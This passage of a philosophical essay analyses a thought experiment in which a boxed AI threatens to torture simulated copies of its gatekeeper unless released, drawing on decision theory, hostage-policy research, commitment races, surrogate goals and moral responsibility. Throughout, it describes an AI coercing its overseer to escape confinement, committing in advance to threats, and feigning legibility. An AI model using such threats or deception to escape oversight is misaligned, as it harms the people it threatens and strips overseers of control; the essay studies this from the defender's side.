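- If he expects them to pay, both the model and the real victim read the letter, and he may give each possibility a credence of 0.5. Refusing would save the real victim $1,000 if he is the model, but would cost an extra $999,000 if he is the real victim. He should therefore pay.

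A gatekeeper who follows causal decision theory and already expects to refuse has reason to keep refusing, but one who expects to release the AI has reason to release it. The argument can therefore support an existing policy of refusal, but it gives no reason to adopt one.

This reply fits Armstrong's story much better than it fits ordinary blackmail, because the AI claims to run conscious copies. Suppose the AI first runs one copy of Dave to predict what he will do. It threatens the original and makes the other million copies only if that copy gives in. If Dave is confident that anyone in his position would refuse, he should conclude that he is the test copy. If he then refuses, the AI never threatens the original or makes the million copies. Yudkowsky's claim that he would never find himself in this situation is therefore true of the flesh-and-blood Yudkowsky, but not of a conscious copy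 that an AI runs to predict him.

The test copy in Armstrong's story has more to lose than the model in the blackmailer's head, because the AI has threatened to torture him if he refuses. Torturing him would gain the AI nothing, since it would already have its prediction, but a selfish copy might not take the risk. If he gives in to save himself, the AI learns that the original Dave would give in too, and threatens him. A policy of refusal can protect the original only if his copies will stick to it when they are afraid for themselves. They might do so out of concern for other people, out of pride, or because they have inherited an arrangement that leaves them no choice.

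### What happens when governments refuse to pay

Nobody has tested a policy of refusal on an AI that simulates people, but many governments have one for kidnappers. Under a no-concessions policy, a government won't pay ransoms, release prisoners or make other concessions to free hostages. Supporters expect kidnappers to lose interest in taking hostages who will bring them nothing. The American policy dates from 1973, when terrorists in Khartoum demanded the release of prisoners and then murdered the United States ambassador and his deputy.

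Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reviews the evidence, beginning with research he led at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1970s. His team studied hostage incidents in nine countries in detail, most of them in Latin America, and found little correlation between how a government negotiated and whether further kidnappings followed. With so few countries, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Governments may also adopt a tough policy because kidnappings are already common, which would make the policy look less effective than it is.

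A larger statistical study by Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler (2016) came to a different conclusion. They divided countries into three groups according to how often they made concessions, and estimated how many more kidnappings followed when terrorists got what they wanted. The increase was between 64% and 87% in 2001–2013, depending on the group, and between 26% and 57% in 1978–2013. Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024), in *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, rely on this study when they call the policy an effective way to reduce hostage-taking, though not to eliminate it. They also cite evidence that people already in captivity are less likely to come home safely if the government refuses to make concessions.

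RAND's summary of Jenkins's paper is more sceptical, reporting that recent research, with one exception, also casts doubt on deterrence. American Security Project's *Hostage Diplomacy* argues that the policy failed because kidnappers took more Americans hostage between 2001 and 2016 than people of any other nationality. That count is weak evidence, because it doesn't account for how many Americans were living or travelling in dangerous places, or how many more Americans might have been kidnapped if Washington had paid.

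Jenkins gives several reasons why a no-concessions policy might not deter kidnappers. They may not know about it or believe it. They may want something that the government can't withhold, such as publicity, a political crisis or a human shield against attack. They often make their demands to a different government. Families and companies may pay even when governments won't. Governments also break their own rules. The United States secretly sold arms to Iran in the 1980s to get hostages out of Lebanon. In 2013, the G8 countries promised not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but Mertes and colleagues report that Germany, France and Italy paid millions soon afterwards.

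Even Americans may be unsure whether their government's policy is never to concede to terrorists. Mertes and colleagues asked 301 Americans how far they agreed that it was, and the average answer was 5.4 on a scale from 1 to 7. If Americans are unsure, kidnappers in another country may be too.

An AI with an accurate copy of Dave could tell whether he would really refuse or only claims he would, while kidnappers have to rely on announcements and newspaper reports. The AI would also have fewer other uses for its victims, because simulated people inside a sealed computer can't bring it publicity or serve as human shields. For both reasons, Yudkowsky's argument should work better against such an AI than a no-concessions policy works against kidnappers.

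An AI that can't predict what the gatekeeper will do is more like a kidnapper. If concessions increased its threats by the 64% to 87% that Brandt and his colleagues estimated for kidnappings, a gatekeeper who refused would still face more than half as many threats as one who gave in. With a million copies and L at 100,000, refusal would then be the better policy only if the AI carried out fewer than about one in six rejected threats.

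The AI's threat also takes far less effort than a kidnapping, since it needs only a few lines of text. Jenkins concludes that what happens to the kidnappers seems to matter most in reducing kidnappings. Kidnappings decline where the authorities catch kidnappers, punish them severely and destroy their organisations. Brandt and his colleagues found that killing or wounding terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, but many of the terrorists in their later data were religious extremists who may have been willing to die. An AI that wants to survive has more reason than they did to fear punishment, so a gatekeeper who resets it after a threat should deter it better than one who only refuses to let it out.

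## AIs that commit first, and demands that are not threats

A policy of refusal deters an AI that makes threats only when it expects to gain from them. It may fail against an AI that has committed to threatening every gatekeeper and torturing the copies after every refusal, whatever it predicts the gatekeeper will do. It may also fail if the gatekeeper can't tell a threat from a bargain, because an AI could then present its demand as something the policy doesn't cover.

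### The Baron and the Countess

In *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), Armstrong describes a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. Baron Chastity is having an affair with the Countess of Rectitude and says he will reveal it unless she pays him. Exposure would hurt him as much as her:

| | The Countess pays | The Countess doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| The Baron reveals the affair | Baron −90, Countess −110 | Baron −100, Countess −100 |
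| The Baron stays silent | Baron 10, Countess −10 | Baron 0, Countess 0 |

Once the Countess has decided, the Baron always does better by staying silent. If he were still free to choose, he would have no more reason to carry out his threat than an uncommitted AI would. Armstrong therefore lets him fix in advance how he will respond to each of her answers. He has four possible plans:

| The Baron's plan | The Countess's best answer | Baron | Countess |
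|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Stay silent whatever she does | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she doesn't pay | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The last plan is best for the Baron, so he commits to it and the Countess pays. He never has to reveal anything, so it doesn't matter how much doing so would hurt him. Armstrong notes that the Baron could just as well threaten to burn down his own palace or switch on a hostile AI, as long as he could commit to doing it. Similarly, torturing three million copies may waste computing power, but an AI that is sure Dave will give in expects never to have to do it.

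The Baron wins because he works out how the Countess would respond to each of his plans, while she treats his plan as a fact she can't influence. Yudkowsky called this position a "superior epistemic vantage", and Armstrong argues that two people can't each hold it over the other. The predictor in Newcomb's problem holds it over the chooser. Someone who held it over the Baron could protect the Countess. For example, if her brother the Archduke committed to shooting the Baron for blackmailing her, the Baron would keep quiet.

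Readers asked why the Countess couldn't have committed never to pay. One commenter answered that whoever commits first wins. If the Baron knows about her commitment before he makes his threat, he gains nothing by making it, but if he has already committed himself, her refusal ruins them both. Another commenter pointed out that the workshop had concluded only that a Countess who takes the Baron's plan as given will give in, not that every Countess must.

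A third commenter thought it shouldn't matter who commits first, because anyone who wishes she had committed earlier can act as though she had. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares claim for functional decision theory. But a Baron who wishes he had committed before the Countess can reason the same way.

Dave and the AI can get into the same contest. Take a million copies with T at one unit and L at 100,000, and an AI that values its freedom at 100 points and loses 20 if Dave resets it:

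| | Dave refuses every threat | Dave gives in to threats he believes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI threatens everyone and always follows through | AI loses 20, harm of 1,000,000 units | AI gains 100, harm of 100,000 units |
| The AI threatens only people who would give in | No threat, no harm | AI gains 100, harm of 100,000 units |

If the AI has irrevocably chosen the top row, Dave does less harm by giving in. If Dave has irrevocably chosen to refuse, the AI does better in the bottom row. Each therefore wants to commit first so that the other will adjust. If neither adjusts, they end up in the top-left cell, the worst result for both.

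The argument that a gatekeeper who firmly refuses is protected because the AI can predict his refusal assumes that the AI adjusts its policy to his. A reply in the forum discussion of DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) questions this assumption. It may be irrational to threaten someone who you know will refuse, but the threatener may have committed itself earlier, when it expected that person to follow a different policy. Armstrong's AI might have committed itself before it spoke to Dave, based on what it knew about people in general.

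An AI that can predict individual gatekeepers has a reason not to commit in advance to threatening all of them. Suppose 70% of gatekeepers would give in. If the AI predicts each one first and threatens only those who would give in, it gains an average of 70 points per gatekeeper. If it commits to threatening everyone, it gains 100 points from each gatekeeper who gives in and loses 20 on each who refuses, for an average of 64. Blind commitment is better only if news of it raises the share who give in above 75%. Gatekeepers who would refuse even a committed AI therefore make such commitments less attractive, but this doesn't help one of them who faces an AI that has already committed.

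### Why Dave might refuse to look at the proof

A commitment can influence Dave only if he believes in it. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, Ellsberg (1968) says the threatener's problem is to make the threat plausible enough, which may fall well short of making it certain. If Dave counts everyone's suffering and believes everything else the AI says, then with the figures above he has reason to give in once he thinks the chance that the AI will follow through is above 10%.

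*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes an early idea that AI systems could prove their commitments by letting each other, or a trusted third party, inspect their source code. This assumed that advanced AIs would have elegant designs that other intelligent systems could understand. Today's language models are networks of billions of numbers, and nobody can reliably predict from those numbers what a model will do next year. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI might create subordinate programs that follow instructions others can audit. Armstrong's AI could write a short program that tortures the copies unless Dave releases the AI, and let him read every line. But Dave would also have to know that the AI couldn't change the program later or stop it from running.

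Readers of Armstrong's post raised the more basic objection that Dave has a reason not to examine the proof, since he is better off if the AI can't make a believable commitment. If he doesn't look, and his credence stays below 10%, he will refuse. An AI that foresees this gains nothing by preparing a proof. One reader added that most people couldn't follow such a proof anyway, or be sure that the AI hadn't hidden a flaw in it.

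Another reader replied that the AI might already have committed to carrying out the threat if Dave refused to look. The first reader said he would look if he believed that, but asked how he could have come to believe it instead of the opposite. The commitment to punish people who don't look needs its own proof, and Dave can refuse to look at that proof too. The AI could also commit to punishing that refusal, but however many commitments it adds, Dave would have to believe one of them without having examined a proof.

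Given Armstrong's assurance that the AI is trustworthy, Dave would only have to read the threat to know that the AI will carry it out. Ignorance could then protect him only if he didn't read the message. The laboratory could arrange this by having one person read the AI's messages and giving the power to release it to someone who never sees them. This gives the AI less reason to make threats, but it doesn't save the copies if the AI has bound itself to torture them anyway.

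An AI with an accurate copy of Dave can easily check his commitment. Being easy to read is usually a weakness in a negotiation, but here it helps Dave, because his commitment can deter the AI only if the AI knows about it.

### Racing to commit

If the first to commit wins, everyone has a reason to commit quickly. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions, and so don't care whether someone created their present options out of malice. He calls them bullies, because they make threats whenever they expect to profit, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputations. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, but if both do so at the same moment,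 they crash.

Kokotajlo explains that which agent commits "first" depends on what each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. An agent that learns of another's commitment before making its own will adapt to it, so each has a motive to commit itself before learning too much, which means making its most important decisions when it knows least.

In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each commit themselves to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. One objects to demands for more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose they are dividing 100 units of some resource, and the second AI can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky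 solution gives the first AI about 67 and the second about 33. If each AI has committed to the rule that gives it more, the first demands about 67 units and the second demands 50, which is more than the total, and each considers the other a bully. Kokotajlo imagines such AIs meeting many years after making their commitments and going to war.

Kokotajlo argues that advanced AIs may not share people's tendency to avoid ruinous battles over threats. People find it hard to bind themselves to a threat, whereas an AI might do it by changing its own code. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and asks how badly this might have gone if she could have committed herself to it. AIs may also be harder to retaliate against and may care less about their reputations. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he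 thinks the stakes are high enough to justify more work on them.

Yudkowsky thinks that only foolish agents would get into such races. In his example, two people can share $10 if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing if they don't. If the other person insists on $6, and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, he agrees with a probability slightly below five in six. The other person can then expect slightly less than $5 on average, so they gain nothing by demanding more than $5, and they and Yudkowsky still usually reach an agreement.

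Dave could adapt this to the AI's threat by giving in just rarely enough that the AI doesn't expect to gain from making it. With the figures above, the AI has no reason to threaten someone who gives in only 16% of the time. If a committed AI threatens him anyway, the expected harm is 856,000 units, compared with a million if he always refuses. But this depends on the AI having a lot to lose from a failed threat.

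Another researcher, who had worked on the problem on and off since 2009, doubted that Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game could become a general decision theory. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem. Kokotajlo suggested that an agent could have a firm rule against letting others exploit it and a way to recognise attempts. He conceded that this wouldn't stop an attacker that had committed itself to causing harm even if it gained nothing.

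### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals address this remaining danger by making threats less harmful when someone carries them out. An agent adopts a new goal that it doesn't otherwise care about, and treats threats to that goal as seriously as threats to what it already values. In one example, someone who fears being killed comes to dread being shot with a water pistol just as much. A threatener who knows this has as much to gain from threatening her with a water pistol as with a gun, and if she refuses and he carries out the water pistol threat, she gets wet instead of being killed.

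According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year. Oesterheld later developed the idea into a more general theory of safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni defines these as changes to the parties' bargaining strategies that make everyone better off whatever their original strategies were. The parties don't have to agree on what is fair, and neither gives up bargaining power.

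For Dave, the surrogate might be a simulation of an empty blue room. He would have to dread a million blue rooms as much as a million tortured copies, and be just as likely to release the AI to prevent either. The AI could then threaten him with blue rooms, which take much less computation to simulate than people. Suppose a policy of refusal carries a 1% chance that the AI threatens him by mistake and follows through. With a million copies, replacing torture with blue rooms reduces the expected harm from 10,000 units to almost nothing. But if Dave gives in, the AI still goes free and causes the harm L. Surrogate goals therefore help people who refuse much more than people who give in.

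A human probably could not adopt such a goal. Dave might say he dreads blue rooms, but an AI with an accurate copy of him would know he was lying and go back to threatening torture. An AI could more plausibly change its own goals, or instruct a representative to act as though they had changed, but the other side would still have to trust the arrangement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies safe Pareto improvements that rely on promises others can check only afterwards. Across this and two other settings, the paper gives efficient ways to tell whether an improvement exists in some cases and shows that the problem is computationally hard in others. DiGiovanni warns that AIs or the people overseeing them may first make commitments that rule out such improvements.

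### Torture after an escape

One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that the AI could also commit to postponing the torture until it escapes by some other route. The hardware in the box would then no longer limit the number of copies.

Let e be the chance that the AI eventually escapes without Dave's help. An escape would lead to both the harm of its freedom and the torture, so the expected harm of refusing is e × (L + N × T). With e at 0.01, L at 100,000 and a million copies, this is 11,000 units, and Dave should refuse. With a billion copies, it is about 10 million units, and releasing the AI does less harm. But if Dave can lower e to one in a million by permanently deleting the AI, the expected harm of refusing falls to about 1,000 units. The postponed threat is therefore a strong reason to delete the AI, and a reason to release it only if Dave can't delete it.

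The threat to the gatekeeper also changes. If Dave is one of these later copies, the original has already refused and the AI has escaped. He can't tell whether years have passed outside, because his memories end in the same room. Suppose he is certain that the original refuses, that e is 0.01, and that an escaped AI would make a million copies. His credence that he is a copy is about 1% under the self-sampling assumption with the narrow population, and about 99.99% under the self-indication assumption.

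Once free, the AI would have nothing left to gain from Dave, so it would torture the copies only if it had a commitment, a grudge or a reputation to protect. But it would have so much computing power that the torture might use very little of it, and even a weak motive might be enough. The same reader suggested that other AIs with similar goals might torture the copies on its behalf. They would need to know what had happened in the room and enough about Dave to copy him. He could make that less likely by destroying the records along with the machine.

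Another reader proposed a counter-threat. Dave could save the AI's memory so that people with better computers could later rescue the copies, give them good lives, work out what the AI valued and destroy it. The reader didn't recommend this, because it would start a contest of threats that humans were badly equipped to win. Saving the memory would also preserve the AI, which is what Dave most needs to destroy.

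The postponed threat resembles Roko's basilisk, an argument about a future superintelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it, perhaps by torturing simulations of them. A member of the same forum, writing as Roko, posted the argument in July 2010, and Yudkowsky deleted the post. The argument was supposed to endanger only people who had thought about it, so it was named after the basilisk of legend, which kills anyone who looks at it.

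In Roko's argument, nobody has issued a threat. Armstrong's AI exists and has made a specific demand of someone who can comply. Roko's AI doesn't exist yet, so its supposed victim has to invent the demand and then persuade herself that it is real. She could as easily imagine an AI that punishes people who *did* help to build it, and she has received no message that would be evidence for either.

Roko's scenario also requires people to predict what the AI will do, and no human can simulate a superintelligence the way Armstrong's AI may be able to simulate Dave. Once Roko's AI existed, it could no longer change whether people had helped create it, so punishing them would be pointless unless they had accurately predicted the punishment. The AI has no reason to punish someone who can't make such predictions or would ignore them. She can therefore dismiss the basilisk without deciding how to answer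 a real threat.

### What counts as a threat

One reader of Armstrong's post thought the right policy was obviously to ignore blackmail and respond to offers of trade that benefit both sides, but he admitted that he couldn't derive this from a decision theory. The policy also requires some way of telling blackmail from trade.

On one approach, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than the baseline, which is what would happen if the other side did nothing. Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* adds that the extorter must like the victim's surrender best, the victim must like it less than the baseline, and the extorter must prefer not to carry out the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* has an example that meets all these conditions. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each, and Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself.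 She threatens to press it unless he gives her $1,000. Bob would have $9,000 if he paid, which is less than the baseline but more than the $0 he would have if she pressed the button. Alice would have $11,000 if he paid and $9,500 if she pressed it.

The demand from Armstrong's AI is a threat on this approach, because nobody would be tortured if the AI did nothing. But the answer can depend on when the baseline begins. If the AI starts torturing the copies before it speaks to Dave and then offers to stop in return for its freedom, doing nothing would mean the torture continued, so its demand would look like a generous offer. The baseline could begin before the torture did, but one forum contributor asked why Dave should care about a situation that is no longer possible.

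People's expectations about the baseline also vary. If a bystander demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of the water, the worst he proposes to do is leave her there. Most people would still call the demand extortion, because they expect him to save her for free.

A second approach, based on motive, counts a demand as a threat if the other side would do the harm only to influence you. Armstrong tried a similar definition and tested it on the case of the Baron and the Countess. The Baron plainly blackmails the Countess when he instructs an assistant to publish the couple's letters unless she gives him a valuable vase. Publication would embarrass him too, so his plan makes sense only as a way of getting the vase.

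But the definition also covers much of ordinary business. In one example, the Countess owns the left winged sandal of the god Hermes, and the Baron rushes to buy the right one to sell to her at an inflated price. He has no use for it, and she would rather he left it in the shop for her to buy. After spending 19.98 pieces of silver to get it, he binds himself not to sell it for less than 20. Each step makes sense only as a way of getting more money out of her, but many people would call this sharp trading rather than blackmail.

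In the hardest case the other readers posed for Dave, an AI creates a billion people, starts torturing them and offers to stop permanently in exchange for something. One reader argued that Dave should refuse if the AI began the torture to put pressure on him, but accept if it tortures people because it enjoys it. In the second case, refusing would not have prevented the torture, because the AI would have done it anyway, and a deal could benefit both sides. Dave would still have to decide whether the AI's terms are acceptable, especially if it demands its freedom.

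This rule gives an AI a reason to become cruel. If gatekeepers give in only to AIs that enjoy torture, an AI that wants something from them could change itself to enjoy torture. A reply in the thread added that Dave would have to look arbitrarily far back into an AI's past, since it might have decided to enjoy torture a billion years ago to improve its bargaining position. It would be simpler for an AI to lie about enjoying torture. Suppose one AI in a hundred really enjoys it, and the other 99 would start torturing people only if they could gain something by it. If Dave can't tell them apart and gives in to the one, he gives the other 99 a reason to start.

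A third approach, based on norms, counts a demand as a threat if the side making it says it will do something it has no right to do. This explains why the bystander at the pond is an extortionist and the Baron with his sandal may not be. It also explains why a law against theft isn't blackmail, although the government threatens thieves with a punishment that is costly to carry out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* includes criminal prosecution among the "legitimate" threats that make extortion harder to distinguish from other demands.

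| Case | By baseline | By motive | By norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI will create and torture copies unless Dave frees it | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| An AI began torturing people for leverage and offers to stop | Threat or offer, depending on when the baseline begins | Threat | Threat |
| An AI tortures people for pleasure and offers to stop | Threat or offer, depending on when the baseline begins | Offer | Threat |
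| The Baron buys a sandal to sell to the Countess at an inflated price | Threat or offer, depending on when the baseline begins | Threat | Offer |
| A government will imprison people who steal, in order to deter them | Threat | Threat | Legitimate |

The norm-based approach works poorly for the AI that tortures for pleasure. Dave would have to refuse even a small concession that would end the torture, although his refusal would deter nobody. The approach also requires the two sides to agree about who has a right to what, and the AIs in Kokotajlo's example went to war because they didn't. Armstrong's AI might claim that its builders had no right to confine it. To save the Earth, Elga's Philosophy Defense Force threatens to torture Dr. Evil's duplicate. This is a threat by both baseline and motive, but the Force would say that it was acting within its rights.

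Motive is the test for a threat that best fits the purpose of a refusal policy, because refusing prevents harm only when the other side would not have caused it without hope of a reward. One forum contributor suggested asking what the other side would do if it thought you couldn't respond to incentives. If Dave were replaced by a locked door, an AI seeking leverage would torture nobody, while one that enjoyed torture would carry on. Dave can't directly observe what the AI would do in that case, and an AI that wants to be free has an obvious reason to pretend it enjoys torture. He should therefore assume that torture linked to a demand is a threat unless he has strong evidence from before the demand that the AI would have done it anyway.

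A warning also differs from a threat, because the speaker reports a danger rather than creating one to influence the listener. If the AI says that the laboratory is on fire, Dave should check, even if he ignores all threats. If it says that a disease will kill millions unless Dave lets the AI out to find a cure, it is combining a warning with an offer, and Dave can judge whether the cure is likely and worth the risk.

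An AI that has committed itself can make a threat sound like a warning. It could start a program that it can no longer stop, then say it is merely warning Dave what the program will do to his copies if he refuses. If the AI started the program to get itself released, the program is part of a threat, and Dave's policy of refusal should cover it, even if the AI's statement is true and the AI regrets having started the program.

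## What release would cost, and who answers for the torture

So far L, the badness of releasing the AI, has been an illustrative number. A real gatekeeper would have to estimate it from what he knows about the AI, including that it has just threatened to torture millions of people. If he decides that refusing would still lead to more suffering than releasing the AI, he also has to ask whether he or the AI would be responsible for the torture.

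### What the AI might do once free

Because the AI could get far more computing power outside the box, releasing it may lead to more torture than refusing. Suppose the AI would certainly torture three million copies if Dave refused, and that once free it could simulate a thousand times as many people. A gatekeeper who cared only about reducing expected torture would then refuse if there were more than one chance in a thousand that the freed AI would torture them all.

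Whether a freed AI would threaten people depends on how strong it became. It would have a reason to make threats as long as someone could withhold something it wanted, such as a government that controlled its power supply. An AI strong enough to take whatever it wanted would not need threats, but it might kill everyone while taking it.

L also depends on what would happen if Dave kept the AI confined. Suppose there is a 30% chance that another laboratory will soon release an equally dangerous AI whatever Dave does, and that two such AIs would do no more harm than one. L is then 70% of what it would otherwise be. Dave shouldn't rely on the AI's estimate of the chance of another release, because the AI has a motive to exaggerate it.

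The AI promises nothing about people outside, so it could keep its word and still do enormous harm. If Dave knows that the AI is trustworthy, as in the case Armstrong added, he can ask what it plans to do once free. The answer would help him estimate L, and if the AI declined to answer, he would have reason to expect the worst. If he doesn't know that, a promise of good behaviour is worth little, because nobody could enforce it. One reader of Armstrong's post compared the AI to a young Stalin who promises not to torture your family later if you support his rise to power now.

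### Good aims and a terrible threat

Another reader argued instead that keeping the AI confined may be a serious mistake if Dave has very good reason to believe that it has good aims, and it thinks its freedom is important enough to justify threatening millions of people with torture. The AI might know of a danger that only it can prevent. If it could also predict that Dave would give in, it would expect never to torture anyone, so its moral rules might not stop it from making the threat. A second reader accepted this argument but pointed out that a hostile AI could work it out too, and would then have even more reason to make the same threat.

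When someone asked Yudkowsky whether such behaviour fitted his idea of an AI with good aims, he said he wouldn't question it afterwards if it worked, but that making the threat in advance seemed to require unreasonable certainty about a noisy human brain. If the AI always keeps its word and has threatened to torture a million copies, even a one-in-a-thousand chance that Dave will refuse means an expected thousand victims, which the AI's freedom would have to outweigh.

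Another reader argued that an honest AI with good aims could get out more easily by promising to be benevolent, because Dave would believe it. Choosing a threat instead is evidence that this AI couldn't honestly make that promise.

Suppose an AI with good aims would make such a threat 1% of the time, and one with bad aims 30% of the time. If Dave began by thinking the two equally likely, he should now think there is only about a 3% chance that its aims are good. Even if he began 99% sure that its aims were good, his confidence should fall to about 77%, which leaves nearly a one in four chance that he would be releasing a hostile AI. He would need other evidence, and kind words, good arguments or good behaviour in the box wouldn't count, since either AI could provide them.

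### Releasing an AI only if it will keep its promise

Nate Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argues that a decision to release an AI has to depend on what the AI would actually do afterwards. He imagines a confined AI that cares only about making paperclips and offers its gatekeeper half the universe in return for its freedom. Once it controls the universe, an AI that follows functional decision theory will honor the deal only if its decision to do so made a difference to its release. If the gatekeeper could tell which AIs would honor the deal and released only those, the decision did make a difference, and the AI should hand over half. If he was guessing, he would have released the AI anyway, and it gets twice as many paperclips by keeping everything.

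Soares considers a gatekeeper who inspects an AI he only partly understands and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will keep its promise to hand over half the universe if released. That chance is worth a quarter of the universe, which the gatekeeper thinks is better than he can expect from the next dangerous AI, so he lets it out. But he would also release every treacherous AI that looked the same to him, so none of them gains anything by being honest.

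The gatekeeper doesn't need perfect judgement to change this. Let a be the chance that he releases an AI that would keep its promise, b the chance that he releases one that would break it, and c the share of its gains from freedom that the AI gives up by keeping it. Being honest is the better policy for the AI if

a × (1 − c) > b.

If the AI must give up half of what it gains to keep the promise, Dave has to be more than twice as likely to release an honest AI as a treacherous one. If it gives up only 1%, he could release half of the treacherous AIs, as long as he released more than 50.5% of the honest ones. Dave would therefore do better to ask for a promise the AI can keep without giving up much, such as never simulating anyone in pain, than for half the universe.

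Even a small difference may be hard to achieve, because it has to reflect what the AI will decide long after the conversation. Soares points out that an honest AI has a reason to make its mind easy to read, but a treacherous one has an even stronger reason to make its mind falsely appear easy to read. He suspects that anyone who could see through this would understand minds well enough to build an AI with good aims, and would have no need to bargain with a bad one. His argument doesn't apply to an AI that values honesty for its own sake, but Dave would have to find out that the AI has this value, which is just as difficult.

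A gatekeeper who gives in to Armstrong's AI is in a worse position than the one who guesses. He releases it because of what it will do to the copies if he refuses, and he would release any other AI that could make the same threat. His decision doesn't depend on how the AI will treat people once free, so a and b are equal, and the AI gains nothing by treating them well.

### Jim and the captain

Suppose Dave has considered all this and still thinks refusing would lead to more suffering than releasing the AI. He might say that the AI would be torturing the copies, and that he isn't responsible for what it does. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar thought in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart.

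The University of Notre Dame's *Bernard Williams, “Against Utilitarianism”* retells Williams's example of a traveller called Jim, who arrives in the square of a small South American town. Soldiers have tied twenty Indigenous inhabitants against a wall. The captain explains that he is about to have them killed as a warning to people who protest against the government. In honour of his visitor, he offers Jim the privilege of killing one himself. If Jim accepts, the others will go free, but if he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. The prisoners beg him to accept.

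Under utilitarianism, Jim should shoot, because one death is better than twenty. Williams thought this was probably the right answer, but he objected to how easily utilitarians reach it. Utilitarians hold people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, a doctrine Williams called negative responsibility. Florida International University's *Lecture Supplement on Bernard Williams’ “Against Utilitarianism”* quotes his concession that, if Jim refused, the victims' relatives could truly tell him, "You could have prevented it". But Williams denied that Jim would have made the deaths happen, since Pedro would have killed the victims.

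He also objected that utilitarianism threatens a person's integrity, and Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) notes that he put more emphasis on this objection. People build their lives around commitments, but a utilitarian has to abandon his whenever someone else's plans change which option has the best consequences. If Dave has spent his career trying to keep dangerous AI systems under control, he would have to release one because it had arranged for release to have the better consequences. The objection explains well what is offensive about the demand, but it is less clear whether it justifies refusing, since a copy facing a thousand years of torture might think Dave was paying too much attention to his own character.

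Someone who thinks Jim should shoot doesn't have to think Dave should give in. The captain had already decided to kill the prisoners when Jim arrived, so by the test of motive he is making an offer, and Jim can save nineteen people without rewarding a threat. The AI would torture the copies only to influence Dave, and if he gave in, it would learn that threats work.

In another way, it is easier for Dave to give in than for Jim, because Dave would only have to open the box, not kill anybody himself. The AI would do whatever harm followed. But Dave is also more closely connected to the threatened torture than Jim is to the killings. Although the torture would be the AI's project, Dave helped to build the AI, while Jim is a stranger passing through the town.

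### The terrorists and the mother

A 1981 article by Alan Gewirth, reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992), has a case closer to Armstrong's. Gewirth asks whether any right is absolute, meaning that nothing could justify violating it. In his example, terrorists with nuclear weapons threaten to destroy a distant city unless Abrams, a lawyer who lives there, publicly tortures his mother to death. The threat is credible because they have already murdered several prominent residents, and have shown the weapons to a kidnapped scientist and released him to confirm that they exist.

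Gewirth argues that Abrams must refuse, because his mother has an absolute right not to die by torture at the hands of her own son. But thousands of innocent people in the city have a right to life too. Gewirth considers three familiar ways of showing that Abrams wouldn't violate their rights, and finds that none is enough by itself:

- Abrams wouldn't intend their deaths. But manufacturers who knowingly put cancer-causing additives in food don't intend anyone's death either, and they are still responsible for the deaths that follow.
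- He would only let them die. But someone who could save a drowning man by throwing him a rope, and doesn't, is also to blame.
- He would be showing respect for his mother as a person. But it is hard to see how he would be respecting the people in the city if he let them die when he could have saved them.

Gewirth's own defence is the principle of the intervening action. Suppose one person's act or omission leads to harm only because a second person then acts. If the second person knows the circumstances and intends the harm, or causes it recklessly, the first person isn't morally responsible for it. The terrorists would therefore be responsible for destroying the city. Gewirth gives the example of Martin Luther King, whose critics blamed him for the riots and deaths that followed his civil rights demonstrations. By this principle, the opponents who caused the violence were responsible for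 it.

Under the same principle, the AI would be responsible for torturing the copies, since it would do so knowingly and deliberately. But Dave could also use the principle to excuse releasing the AI. Any harm it did outside would result from its own later acts too, so if Dave isn't responsible for N × T, he isn't responsible for L either. The principle therefore gives him no reason to prefer refusal. Few people would accept this excuse from a prison officer who unlocked the cell of a man he knew to be a murderer.

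Green (2007), in *Gewirth's absolutism*, tests the principle by supposing that the terrorists demand something much less important and Abrams still refuses. The difficulty, according to notes from Pomona College, is that the principle covers every kind of action, so the terrorists would bear the responsibility even if Abrams could have saved the city without violating anybody's rights. If they had asked him for a cup of coffee, he could refuse, let the city be destroyed, and hold them responsible.

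Gewirth agrees that people should sometimes give in. If someone threatens to kill hostages unless we break a minor promise, he writes, we should obviously break it. The hostage-taker would be just as responsible for those deaths as the terrorists are for destroying the city. The cases differ in how important a right we would violate by giving in, because torturing someone to death violates a right of the highest importance and breaking a minor promise doesn't. Releasing the AI falls somewhere between the two, since Dave would torture nobody himself but would expose many people to torture or death. Dave therefore can't use Gewirth's argument to decide what to do until he knows how great that danger is.

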